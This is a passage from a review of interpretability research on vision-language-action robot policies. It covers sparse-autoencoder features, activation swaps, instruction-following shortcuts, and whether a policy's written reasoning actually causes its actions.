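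To test this, the researchers closed the gripper by hand just before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The filtered policy took much longer than the normally trained one. The paper's table gives averages of 12.93 and 3.13 seconds, while its text gives 14.25 and 1.89. The next most effective selection method in the table reached 5.74 seconds, and removing random moments gave 4.34. Without interference, the filtered policy succeeded in all 20 trials, compared with 90% for the normal one. The researchers didn't have to steer the policy to get this result, so it is good evidence that the block identifies something close to failed grasps. However, it comes from at most 15 disturbed trials per policy and covers only one behaviour.

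### How much a name covers

People usually name a feature from the moments when it is most active, so the name can leave out its weaker activity. One SAE feature in the DROID version of π0.5 is most active when the gripper pinches something thin, such as the edge of a plate or a packet of sugar, so Swann and colleagues call it "pinch grasp". It is also active, at about half the strength, when the gripper closes around cans and blocks. An engineer who suppressed it to prevent pinching would probably affect those grasps as well. Another feature responds most to someone's chess pieces in a particular office and more weakly to chessboards elsewhere, so neither "chess" nor "this office" describes it exactly.

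A named feature can also capture only part of its concept, because the concept may be spread over several features. The block for failed grasps missed 25 of the 81 recovery steps. Grant and colleagues removed single SAE features linked to named concepts and found no effect on success in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations. They take this as a sign that the policies store concepts redundantly. If so, a robot may still grasp after its "grasp" feature is removed, even if the feature was named correctly.

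The features depend partly on how the dictionary is trained. Swann and colleagues state on their project page that an SAE feature is not guaranteed to match a single human concept, and that they look for features that reappear when training starts from different random numbers. In seven such runs, the most active features in an episode had similar patterns over time. Jin and colleagues applied a stricter test by matching the directions themselves. Any two runs shared at most two of their five highest-ranked features, and some pairs shared none. Removing each new dictionary's top features still severely damaged π0.5, so the layer was consistently important even though its top features changed between runs. Results can also change with dictionary size. Swann and colleagues kept theirs no larger than the feature vector because bigger ones left many more directions unused.

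A stronger test of a feature's name is whether amplifying the feature produces the named behaviour. In π0.5's action expert, Jin and colleagues found an SAE feature that raised a bowl 0.9 cm higher, on average, when they amplified it by half during the task "put the bowl on the stove". "Lifting the bowl" would have been a natural name. They then gave the robot an unrelated instruction, under which the unmodified policy still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 runs. Under this instruction, amplifying the feature lowered the average lift by 4.1 cm, which was no different from the effect of amplifying random features. The feature could adjust a lift that the policy was already performing but could not cause one.

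## Does the policy act on the concepts it encodes?

A robot that puts the alphabet soup in the basket when told to may have located the soup in the camera image and reached for it, or it may have repeated a motion it learned in training for a similar table scene. Probes and SAE features can't distinguish these explanations, because the policy could encode "soup" in either case. A high success rate can't distinguish them either when the test scenes resemble the training scenes, because both kinds of policy then move the arm to the same place.

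### Why training allows both

LIBERO-Object is one of LIBERO's four sets of ten tasks. Each task has its own scene with six objects and a basket, and the demonstrations in that scene always move the same object. A policy that recognises the scene can therefore produce the right motion without using the instruction.

*APT* (2026) derives a limit on what a policy loses by using only vision. The most that an instruction ℓ can add to the prediction of an action a, once the policy has the image v, is

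I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

where H measures uncertainty. If a scene comes with one instruction in 95% of demonstrations and another in 5%, H(ℓ | v) is about 0.29 bits, so the instruction can improve the prediction by at most that much. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, the limit is zero.

*SCAP* (2026) analyses how training splits weight between two cues that agree. In its simplified model, the predicted action is *a* times a visual cue plus *d* times a language cue. Both cues equal the correct action throughout training, so any weights that add up to 1 give zero error. If both weights start at zero and the visual one grows *g* times as fast, training ends with *a* = *g*/(1 + *g*) and *d* = 1/(1 + *g*). With *g* = 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. When a new instruction contradicts the scene, the old task still makes up 80% of the prediction, a problem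 that could not be detected from the training error.

Real policies depend more on the instruction when the scene doesn't determine the task. In LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, Grant and colleagues found that an empty instruction cut π0.5's success rate from 92.6% to 5.8%. On LIBERO-Object, the rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6%. The effect also depends on the model. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96.0% of LIBERO-Object runs, while SmolVLA succeeded in none. These figures replace Grant and colleagues' earlier claim, in a workshop abstract, that empty instructions left success at its normal level and that "vision completely dominates language".

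### Asking for a different object

Asking for another object in the same scene separates the two accounts better than giving an empty instruction. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) took instructions such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" and named the milk instead, changing nothing else. Every substitute object was visible and within reach, and in simulation each also appeared in the training data. They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future camera images as well as actions. They counted a run as going to an object if the arm made a committed approach to it or tried to handle it.

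| Setting and policy | Went to original object | Went to requested object | Completed original task | Completed new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object, π0.5 | 86.5% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| LIBERO-Object, GR00T N1.7 | 96.5% | 1.3% | 90.9% | 0.5% |
| LIBERO-Object, FastWAM | 98.3% | 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Object, LingBot-VA | 96.3% | 1.8% | 84.4% | 1.3% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 80.8% | 10.8% | 74.2% | 5.8% |
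| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 4.2% | 90.8% | 3.3% |

The robots mostly carried out the old task competently, so a standard test would have counted these runs as successes.

The policies did respond to some changes in language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on the original LIBERO-Object tasks and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal. Replacing only the object names with random nouns had much less effect, lowering it to 96.6% and 81.5%, respectively.

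Linear probes inside π0.5 and GR00T identified the newly requested object almost perfectly. However, the probes' input was the average of the vectors at the instruction's words, so they could succeed as long as those vectors retained some trace of the word "milk". Their accuracy doesn't show that the policy had matched the word to the carton on the table.

The researchers also checked whether the change affected how the policy computed the action. They applied each policy's output layer to vectors from earlier layers, which gives a rough action prediction at every depth. They then measured how far each prediction moved when the instruction changed. Random sentences moved the predictions most, followed by the names of other visible objects and then the names of absent ones. The new instruction therefore affected the action, but the researchers measured only the size of the change, not whether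 the arm would move towards the milk. They also used only one successful run per model.

An attention analysis estimated how much each kind of input contributed to the action expert, based on both the attention weights and the size of the information passed along. Instructions accounted for 26% to 28% of the total in π0.5 on LIBERO and 9.7% on the real robot. A quarter of the total could easily be enough to pick out an object, since an instruction has far fewer words than an image has patches, though Jiang and colleagues call the contribution weak. The effect of fine-tuning is more suggestive. Before fine-tuning, the instruction vectors in π0.5 grouped mainly by requested object. Afterwards, those in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene, though probes could still recover the object. The researchers say that none of these analyses establishes the cause of the failure.

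### Two shortcuts that look alike

Researchers have to intervene on a policy's computation to find what causes its actions. Before doing so, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the positions of the requested object and another object and compared where six VLAs first closed the gripper. Five closed it almost exclusively at the requested object's old position, while π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

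Zhang and colleagues then kept the scene the same and requested a different object, much as Jiang and colleagues had. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the location used in the scene's usual task. π0, π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scene, though it was now somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues call the first behavior a scene shortcut and the second an instruction shortcut. A policy with an instruction shortcut responds to the word "milk" by going to where the milk stood during training.

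This conflicts with the finding that π0.5 mostly stays with the original object. The two studies used different sets of scenes, and their scoring categories can overlap. If the ketchup now stands where the milk stood in training, an arm heading for the milk's old place will pick up the ketchup. Jiang and colleagues would count that run as going to the original object. This could explain some of the disagreement, but it's impossible to tell how much from the published figures.

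In π0.5, an instruction can affect the action by two routes. The vectors for image patches can take in the object's name and pass its location to the vectors for future actions, or the action vectors can take in the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time in the 200 runs with exchanged objects. By a stricter count that excluded reaches a shortcut could explain, the unmodified policy reached the moved object 29 times. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So π0.5 uses the object's current location, but the direct route usually sends the arm to the old one. In the original scenes, the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests don't expose the conflict. π0 never reached the moved object with either route blocked.

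Attention patterns fit this difference. When an object moved, attention from its name followed it in π0.5 but not in π0 or π0-FAST. Jiang and colleagues show a contrary case, in which π0.5's attention stayed on the tomato sauce after a request for BBQ sauce. That example may not be typical, because Zhang and colleagues report that BBQ sauce is one of the objects π0.5 locates poorly by name.

They turned the two blocked versions of the policy into a way of steering it. Let v be the correction that π0.5 predicts in one round of flow matching. The image route's effect, v_g, is v minus the prediction when the main camera's vectors cannot read the object names. The direct route's effect, v_d, is v minus the prediction when the action vectors cannot read the instruction. The robot then uses

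v + 5v_g − v_d

in place of v for the arm's motion. For example, let positive numbers mean movement towards the moved soup and negative ones movement towards its old place. If the policy predicts −2 normally, −3 without the image route and +1 without the direct route, then v_g = 1 and v_d = −3. The new value is −2 + 5 + 3 = 6, and the arm changes direction.

On LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, the steered robot reached the object in 52.6% of runs, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. Success on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers chose the factor of 5 partly on starting positions that were also in the evaluation, so the gains may be slightly overstated. They did not retrain the policy, so it must already have been able to grasp many of these objects in their new places.

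Strengthening the instruction as a whole works less well. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) proposes comparing the policy's prediction with one made without the instruction and exaggerating the difference. When Zhang and colleagues applied this to π0.5, the policy reached for the moved alphabet soup in only 5 of 50 runs, down from 21. In most runs the gripper closed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been, because the method had also strengthened the shortcut.

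### Putting one task's vectors into another

Grant and colleagues argue that fine-tuned VLAs run "motor programs" tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace. Their main evidence comes from swapping activations between tasks. They recorded a policy's activations during a successful run of one task, then started a different task in a different scene and overwrote the new activations with the recorded ones. In π0.5, they did this at layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, at every step and for all 50 future actions. They reasoned that a policy with a general concept of the first task would apply it to the new scene, while one that replays coordinates would repeat the path from the first run.

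They scored the result by comparing directions of action. Cosine similarity is 1 when two actions point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For each step, they computed

Δ = similarity to the recorded task − similarity to the new task.

If the similarities are 0.7 and 0.3, Δ is 0.4 and the step counts as following the recorded task. If they are 0.52 and 0.50, Δ is 0.02, which is a near-tie. The main override rate excludes near-ties, where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05, and is the share of the remaining steps that favour the recorded task. A second rate includes near-ties and counts every step with a positive Δ.

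| Model | Override, ties excluded | Override, ties included | Success on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Ties hardly matter for π0.5, but they make up 60% of the steps for X-VLA, so its 99.8% describes less than half of the behaviour. GR00T's first figure compares actions and its second compares the gripper's velocity, so ties alone don't explain the drop between them. SmolVLA's figure averages 78.6% for swaps in its action expert and 25.6% for swaps in its vision-language part. The swap ruined the new task in every model, but the robot clearly performed the old task in only some of them.

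Even the 99.6% is weaker evidence than it appears. π0.5's action expert has 18 layers, numbered from 0, so layer 17 is the last one before the output. Overwriting its vectors prevents the new scene from affecting the predicted correction. Grant and colleagues confirm that if the robot also starts from the recorded noise, it outputs exactly the recorded action. The experiment therefore shows that the last vectors specify a movement, as they must in any policy, but not that an undisturbed policy chooses its movements by recalling coordinates.

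The override rate is also a loose measure of task performance. It was still 87% when the researchers shuffled the recorded steps into a random order, even though the shuffled steps no longer form the recorded motion.

Swapping may also put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. Only 0.4% of the swapped vectors at layer 16 fell within the range that contained 95% of natural ones. As a control, the researchers inserted random vectors of the same length, which were at least as unusual. The robot then followed the recorded task no more often than chance, so the effect must depend on the content of the recorded vectors rather than on a general disturbance. It remains possible that the swap simply determines the output directly.

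The physical tests have the same limitation. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks with a UR10e arm, then swapped vectors between two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When the arm was instructed to move the toy but given vectors recorded during block stacking, it stacked the blocks in all 26 runs. In the reverse swap, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 runs and reached for it but failed to grasp it in the other eight. Without a swap, the arm never performed the task it wasn't instructed to do, and with random vectors it did so once in 48 runs.

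The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position, closed the gripper there even when nothing was there to grasp, and released at the recorded destination. When the two blocks had traded places, it stacked them in the wrong order. Without the recording swapped in, π0.5 reached for the moved object. So in this setting, the undisturbed policy did respond to the object's current position, and the fixed coordinates came from the recording.

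Grant and colleagues also tested whether more training data would reduce the dependence on coordinates. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, and all 54 swaps produced the recorded task at every dataset size. This result can't answer the question, because overwriting the last layer would determine the action regardless of how the policy was trained. The datasets also differed only in size, not in how they paired instructions with scenes.

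In a less publicised experiment from the same study, the researchers replaced the instruction with filler words and edited the vectors at those positions. They made the edits near the start of π0.5's language model, so every later layer could still use the scene. When they added a single direction for the intended task, the policy succeeded in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 12 for the filler alone, 6 for a random direction and 139 for the true instruction. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T but not in OpenVLA-OFT. This is good evidence that the goal encoded in these vectors can control the policy's actions. However, the edits were derived from runs in the same scene, and the prompt contained no competing instruction.

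### Training that makes the instruction necessary

Most of these failures come from policies fine-tuned on data that rarely require them to connect an object's name with its current position. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on simulated scenes with several objects it could pick up, only one of which matched the instruction. On 100 new scenes, it reached the requested object in 74% of runs. When the researchers named a different object in the same scenes, it reached that one in 72%. Jiang and colleagues had found only 13.0% for π0.5 on LIBERO-Object. The comparison isn't controlled, since the robots and simulators differed, but the 72% result suggests that VLAs can follow a changed request.

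The same policy still had a strong tendency to grasp objects. With an empty instruction, it reached some object in every run and lifted one in 64%. When the instruction named something that wasn't there, it still reached for an object in 99% of runs. A separate version of π0.5, trained for a different robot arm, reached the correct one of two similar objects in only 46% of runs when it had to follow phrases such as "left of the cup". The training was not enough for every model, since π0 reached the requested object in just 34% of runs on familiar categories.

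A policy's dependence on old locations also varies with how far the objects have moved. Zhang and colleagues moved three objects in LIBERO-Goal and left their old places empty. π0.5 reached every object that had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 cm and 24% of those that had moved further. OpenVLA-OFT reached 5% at most. Coordinate replay therefore describes OpenVLA-OFT much better than π0.5. Attention from the action vectors to an object increases as the gripper gets closer, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instruction may select a rough destination and the cameras then correct the approach. This would also explain why hiding the target objects harmed π0.5's performance so much in the masking tests by Shi and colleagues, since a policy can need to see an object to grasp it even if it did not use the image to decide where to go.

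The two shortcuts call for different training data. If the same scene appears with several instructions, as in InstructMove, a policy cannot infer the task from the scene alone. But it can still learn a location for each object's name if the object always stands in the same place. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) therefore recommends visibly different scenes in which the same instruction requires different actions. Varying only the scenes is not enough either, because a policy could still infer the task from the scene if each scene comes with only one instruction.

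Other researchers change the training procedure. *APT* trains the action expert before joining it to the rest of the policy, and *SCAP* hides part of the context during this early stage to give the language cue more influence. *LangForce* (2026) compares the policy with a vision-only version and rewards actions that carry information about the instruction. It reports better results in ambiguous scenes, in simulation and in two real pick-and-place settings. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) finds that visual cues linked to a task pull the action vectors towards the shortcut in early layers, and that later layers correct this in only some models. Its method, task scrubbing, trains the policy to attend more to the instruction.

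Following new instructions and finding moved objects are partly separate skills. Zhang and colleagues tested both on altered LIBERO tasks. When given a new request, the policy trained with *APT* went to the correct object in 50.1% of runs, compared with 44.6% for the released π0.5. When objects were moved, it did so in 54.9% of runs, compared with 62.6% for π0.5. A policy trained with another method, RSS, did better than both, going to the correct object in 58.8% of runs with new requests and 78.7% of runs with moved objects, but it completed only 37.1% and 46.1% of those tasks.

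## Does a robot's written reasoning explain its actions?

Some policies write a short text before they move, such as "the soup is left of the gripper, so move left." Even if the robot then moves left, the policy may have computed the movement in some other way. If the movement does depend on the text, people may not need a probe or a dictionary of SAE features to find the reason, and they could correct a mistaken reason before the arm acts on it.

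Written reasoning in robot policies comes from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted it to robots in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by retraining OpenVLA. Before each action, their policy rephrases the instruction, lists a plan, picks the current sub-task, names a movement such as "move left", and gives the pixel positions of the gripper and the objects. It then generates the action with this text as part of its input.

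The people who demonstrated the tasks never wrote down their reasons, so other models supplied the training text afterwards. One model described the scene and another located the objects. A script turned the arm's recorded motion over the next four steps into a phrase like "move left". Google's Gemini then used the instruction, the scene description and these phrases to write a plan and a brief justification for each movement. The policy therefore learned from after-the-fact explanations of other people's movements. These explanations matched the recorded actions largely because the pipeline had derived them from those actions.

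Embodied chain-of-thought raised OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points over 314 real-robot trials per policy. The written reasoning also helped diagnose failures. In one case, the robot reached for a hammer when told to pick up a screwdriver, and its reasoning had labelled the hammer as the screwdriver. On the hardest tasks, success rose from 32% to 80% when a person could interrupt once per run with a comment such as "the cup is tall", which ChatGPT used to revise the policy's reasoning. Zawalski and colleagues caution that the policy could still write one plan and carry out another, though they often found the two in agreement.

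### Useful, consistent or causal

A policy's written reasoning can improve its performance, agree with its actions, or cause them. The text explains why the robot moved only if it caused the movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that selects the action.

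Training a robot on written reasoning can improve its actions even when it doesn't write any reasoning while acting. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, left the reasoning text out of some training examples so that the policy learned to act with or without it. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, this policy succeeded in 89.4% of runs without writing anything, compared with 90.8% for a policy that wrote out its reasoning in full. Most of the benefit on these tasks seems to have come from how training on the reasoning changed the policy's feature vectors. Extra computation doesn't explain the benefit, since adding meaningless filler tokens lowered success by 3.8 points on average. Writing the text did help on more varied tasks with a real arm. Without it, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle.

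A robot's written reasoning can match its action without influencing it, because both can have the same cause. Suppose a driving policy receives an image of a red light, writes "stop for the red light" and brakes. The image could have produced both the sentence and the braking, even if the part of the network that controls the brakes did not use the sentence.

Foutter and colleagues use an intervention to define the stronger property, mechanistic faithfulness. Their driving policy writes a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a manoeuvre z₃, such as "lane keeping", before producing a trajectory a. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", a mechanistically faithful policy has to turn right, and the camera image o must have no other route by which to restore the original path. For this case, their definition becomes

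p(a | do(z₃ = "turn right"), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z₃ = "turn right")

where "do" means that someone has set the text from outside. The image does not appear on the right-hand side, so it can affect the trajectory only through the text. Taken literally, this is too strict for a usable driver, because "turn right" doesn't specify how sharp the bend is. A more practical version would let the text settle the manoeuvre and the image settle the details.

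Such interventions are hard to train on directly, so Foutter and colleagues substitute behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that five pairs be consistent: image and description, description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and trajectory, and justification and trajectory. They prove that, given a perfect judge, a mechanistically faithful policy always passes all five checks, so an inconsistent text can't be faithful in this sense. The reverse is false. The driver that brakes for the red light without using its own sentence also passes, so a consistent text may still be a rationalisation.

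Real driving models show the same gap. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the text of three models agreed with their driving and whether it influenced that driving. ORION's text agreed best but had no causal effect. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 scored lower on agreement, yet its text strongly influenced the trajectory.

Better driving doesn't reliably come with better explanations either. Foutter and colleagues took 200 driving samples and compared the text an Alpamayo model produced before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Steering accuracy improved most reliably when the later model's text was better, but it also improved when neither text fitted the scene and when the earlier model's text was better. The researchers call the link inconclusive, which is fair for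 200 samples divided into several small groups. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models and found no correlation between how well they answered questions about causes in a traffic scene and how accurately they predicted trajectories. With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation.

### Rewriting the text

The direct test is to change the text and see what the robot does. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* with DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a short reasoning text before each chunk of ten actions. They replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning text or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran each condition 600 times on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks.

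| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the policy | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects replaced | 76.5% |
| Objects replaced | Written by the policy from the faulty instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects replaced | Correct text restored | 59.3% |

Restoring the correct reasoning text while leaving the instruction faulty recovered 47.8 percentage points of lost success, and all ten tasks improved, by 10.0 to 86.7 points. The policy itself wrote the restored text when given the correct instruction and the current camera image. The ten tasks share one scene, so the image could not show which task the user wanted, and only the text still named the original goal. This is good evidence that the text can cause the action.

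However, the recovery was smaller than Trinh and colleagues had predicted before the test. They expected success to end up 5 to 15 points below normal, but it ended up 38.0 points below. The faulty instruction may still have influenced the policy, or the conflict between the two texts may have disrupted it. The faulty instruction also often named an object that wasn't in the scene, so the correct text conflicted with a command the robot could not have carried out. The researchers did not test an empty text under the faulty instruction, which would have separated the benefit of supplying the right text from that of removing the wrong one.

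The effect also depends on how much the robot can infer about the task from the scene. In earlier runs with a correct instruction, replacing the objects in the text lowered scores by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three LIBERO sets, where language matters less for choosing the task.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the same policy with its instructions intact and found that the written reasoning had much less influence. The experiments used LIBERO-Plus, which changes the textures, lighting and surrounding objects in LIBERO scenes. In 100 runs per condition, the policy succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with accurate text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. Reversing the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release", also gave 91%. None of these differences was statistically significant,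 though the test could have missed effects of up to about 10 points. The edits did change the gripper's commands in 19% to 27% of the affected chunks, but not in the direction the words implied.

Karnik and colleagues then compared written intentions to grasp or release with what the fingers did during the next ten steps. The fingers moved as described in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and hardly moved in the rest. The 9.0% probably understates the agreement, because about 81% of all the texts mentioned grasping or releasing, and many of those were presumably written while the arm was still moving into position. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way. When the written intention was to release, the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%. This could happen when the gripper is correctly closing on an object that the text wrongly describes as already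 held.

The two studies of DeepThinkVLA are mostly compatible. When the instruction is correct, the policy usually doesn't need the written reasoning. When the instruction is wrong and the scene doesn't determine the task, the reasoning can supply the goal. It then works as a second instruction, which is useful for correcting a robot but doesn't show how the robot decides in an ordinary run. However, averaged over the four LIBERO sets, wrong object names lowered the score by about 8 points in the runs by Trinh and colleagues, while the results of Karnik and colleagues make a loss of more than 5 points unlikely. Differences in the edits and scenes may explain this.

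Text has more influence in some other models. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate model to predict, from the image and an unfinished text, whether the finished text would be correct. They used it to favour words that led to correct texts, and left the driving or manipulation policy itself unchanged. For Alpamayo 1.5, another AI model judged 90.0% of the texts correct, up from 75.9%. Collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7% in 300 difficult simulated drives, though the reduction was not significant over the full set of 888 drives. Only the text differed, so it must have caused the safer driving. In one scene, Alpamayo had planned to accelerate because the light for going straight was green. It slowed down with a corrected text about the yellow left-turn arrow.

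The same method made DeepThinkVLA's text more accurate but did not improve its actions. The share of correct statements about whether the gripper held an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, while task success stayed between 78% and 79%. Across 1,509 runs, 68 failures became successes and 77 successes became failures. By contrast, when an earlier study, cited by Trinh and colleagues, gave GraspVLA text that didn't match its instructions, the model carried out the task in the text in 94.2% of trials and the one in the instructions in none. Researchers therefore have to test each model to see whether its text causes its actions, preferably in the conditions where people will rely on it.

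### Training and checking for consistency

Foutter and colleagues tried to make reasoning more faithful by rewarding consistency during training. Their critic, Pinocchio, is a vision-language model that judges each of the five pairs separately. They trained it on labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched the majority judgement of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. They then used reinforcement learning to train a driving policy, rewarding both accurate trajectories and consistency as judged by Pinocchio.

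On about 20,000 new scenes from Germany, 61.4% of this policy's outputs passed all five checks, compared with 57.5% for a policy rewarded for reasoning like an expert's and 43.4% for one rewarded only for accurate trajectories. The reported faithfulness gains of 4% and 18% are these differences in percentage points. This policy's trajectory error was about 4% higher than that of the policy rewarded only for accuracy. Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and scored the final test, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. The reward could also have taught the policy to write more fitting reasons without making its actions depend more on them.

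In a further test, Gemini created counterfactual scenes by painting hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 camera images, and then judged whether the text and the trajectory both responded for the same reason. They did in 7.6% of scenes for the policy trained with Pinocchio and in 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement in responsiveness is therefore a difference between about five scenes and three. When text and trajectory were scored separately, the Pinocchio policy's trajectory responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, about twice Alpamayo's rate, but its text did so in only 18.2%. So in at least 13.6% of scenes, the car reacted to a hazard that its text did not take into account, even though its developers had trained it for consistency.

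Another approach leaves the policy as it is and checks its actions while it runs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a version of π0 that writes a plan before each stage of a task. On familiar tasks the plans were always right, and most failures happened because the arm did something else, such as grasping the cream cheese when the plan was to pick up the soup. Their method, SEAL, works as follows:

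1. Sample ten possible action sequences for the current plan.
2. Simulate each one up to the point where the policy would write its next plan.
3. Show GPT-4o the plan, the first image of the episode and the predicted final image, and ask whether the outcome fulfils the plan.
4. Execute the first sequence that passes.

If each sequence independently has a probability p of fulfilling the plan, the chance that at least one of K sequences does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 0.2 and K = 10, this is 89%. Sampling more sequences doesn't help if the policy can't produce a suitable movement.

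SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of runs on familiar tasks and beat earlier methods by up to 15% on new combinations of learned skills. When the camera viewpoint and background changed, it succeeded in 45% of runs, over 17 points more than the next-best method. All tests were in simulation, and SEAL made its predictions using copies of the same simulator. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, either of which could be wrong. GPT-4o also makes mistakes when objects are hidden or the grip is delicate.

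In SEAL, the text has a causal role by design, because a different plan would change which sequences pass. The plan therefore explains why the robot executed a sequence that ends with the soup in its gripper instead of one that ends with the cream cheese. It does not explain how the policy produced either sequence, or why the arm took a particular route, since GPT-4o receives only the first and last images.

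### Reasoning in vectors

Writing out reasoning slows a robot down. Embodied chain-of-thought increased the number of tokens per decision from 7 to 350, and Chen and colleagues made their policies about three times faster by leaving the text out. Some developers also think words are the wrong medium. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that a step such as "pick up the soup" covers many chunks of actions and gives little guidance about the next chunk.

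Their policy, built on π0.5, reasons in up to two vectors that it never turns into words. It compresses each vector to 128 numbers and uses these numbers when generating the motion. During training, a slowly updated copy of the network also has to predict the right actions from the same numbers. The researchers call this reasoning verifiable, but only another network can verify it. On LIBERO-PRO, which alters LIBERO's objects, layouts and instructions, the policy's average success rate was 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5. When objects had moved, it was 39.3%, compared with 26.8%. In driving, *ColaVLA* (2025) also moves all its reasoning into vectors, although the paper describes text-based methods as more interpretable.

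To find out what these vectors represent, researchers have to return to the methods for reading feature vectors. Wu, Matsushima and Ota plotted their vectors in two dimensions while a robot sorted clothes. When someone threw a pair of green socks from the left side to the right during a run, the vectors moved towards the pattern they had when the socks started on the right. The plot suggests that the vectors track the target, but the arm's change of direction could produce the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change the vectors while the socks stayed where they were, and see where the arm went.

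## What does it mean for robot and human representations to match?

The methods covered so far look for human concepts in policies trained only to act well. Developers could instead make matching a person's representation an aim of training, but they would need a definition of a match. Bobu and colleagues propose that a robot's representation is aligned to the extent that a simple calculation turns it into the person's.

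### Two descriptions of one scene

Suppose a person and a robot arm both observe a mug of coffee moving across a desk. Neither can observe the full state of the world, s. The person receives observations o_H through eyes and ears, and the robot receives o_R through cameras and joint sensors. Bobu and colleagues assume that people ignore most of what they see and build a smaller description, φ_H(o_H), of what matters for the task. For the mug, this description might have two entries, the mug's tilt and its distance from the laptop. The robot's description is φ_R(o_R), which could be a policy's feature vector. Both descriptions can draw on a series of observations. For example, a person may have to look around two unfamiliar objects before comparing their shapes.

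The person chooses actions using φ_H, but a robot that learns by imitation has to reproduce those actions from φ_R. It can do this reliably only if φ_R contains the information the person used. Suppose the laptop is always on the left during the demonstrations, the person always steers a mug of coffee around it, and the robot's representation includes the mug's position but not the laptop's. The robot can copy every demonstration by keeping to the right. If someone then moves the laptop to the right, the robot will carry the coffee over it.

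Reward learning has the same weakness. The robot uses the person's behaviour to estimate a reward function, which scores how desirable each situation is, and then plans to get a high score. This can transfer better to new situations because the robot tries to learn why the person acted. But the robot can explain the detour only with the features it has, so it might conclude that the person likes mugs to stay near the right edge of the desk.

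More demonstrations may not help, because people give them to show how to do a task. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) points out that demonstrations teach what matters for the task only indirectly. For the robot to learn that the laptop matters, somebody has to realise that it does and put it in different places across the demonstrations.

The robot could also try to detect that its representation is missing something. In one approach, it assumes that people choose actions with a probability that rises exponentially with reward, and estimates how well any reward it can express explains their choices. If someone keeps pushing the arm away from the laptop, no reward based only on the mug's position fits well, and the robot's confidence in its representation falls. But a clumsy user would have the same effect. Bobu and Peng also describe the opposite error,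 in which a very expressive representation can explain each push in some way, so the robot doesn't detect that it has missed the laptop until after many pushes.

### Four aims and one score

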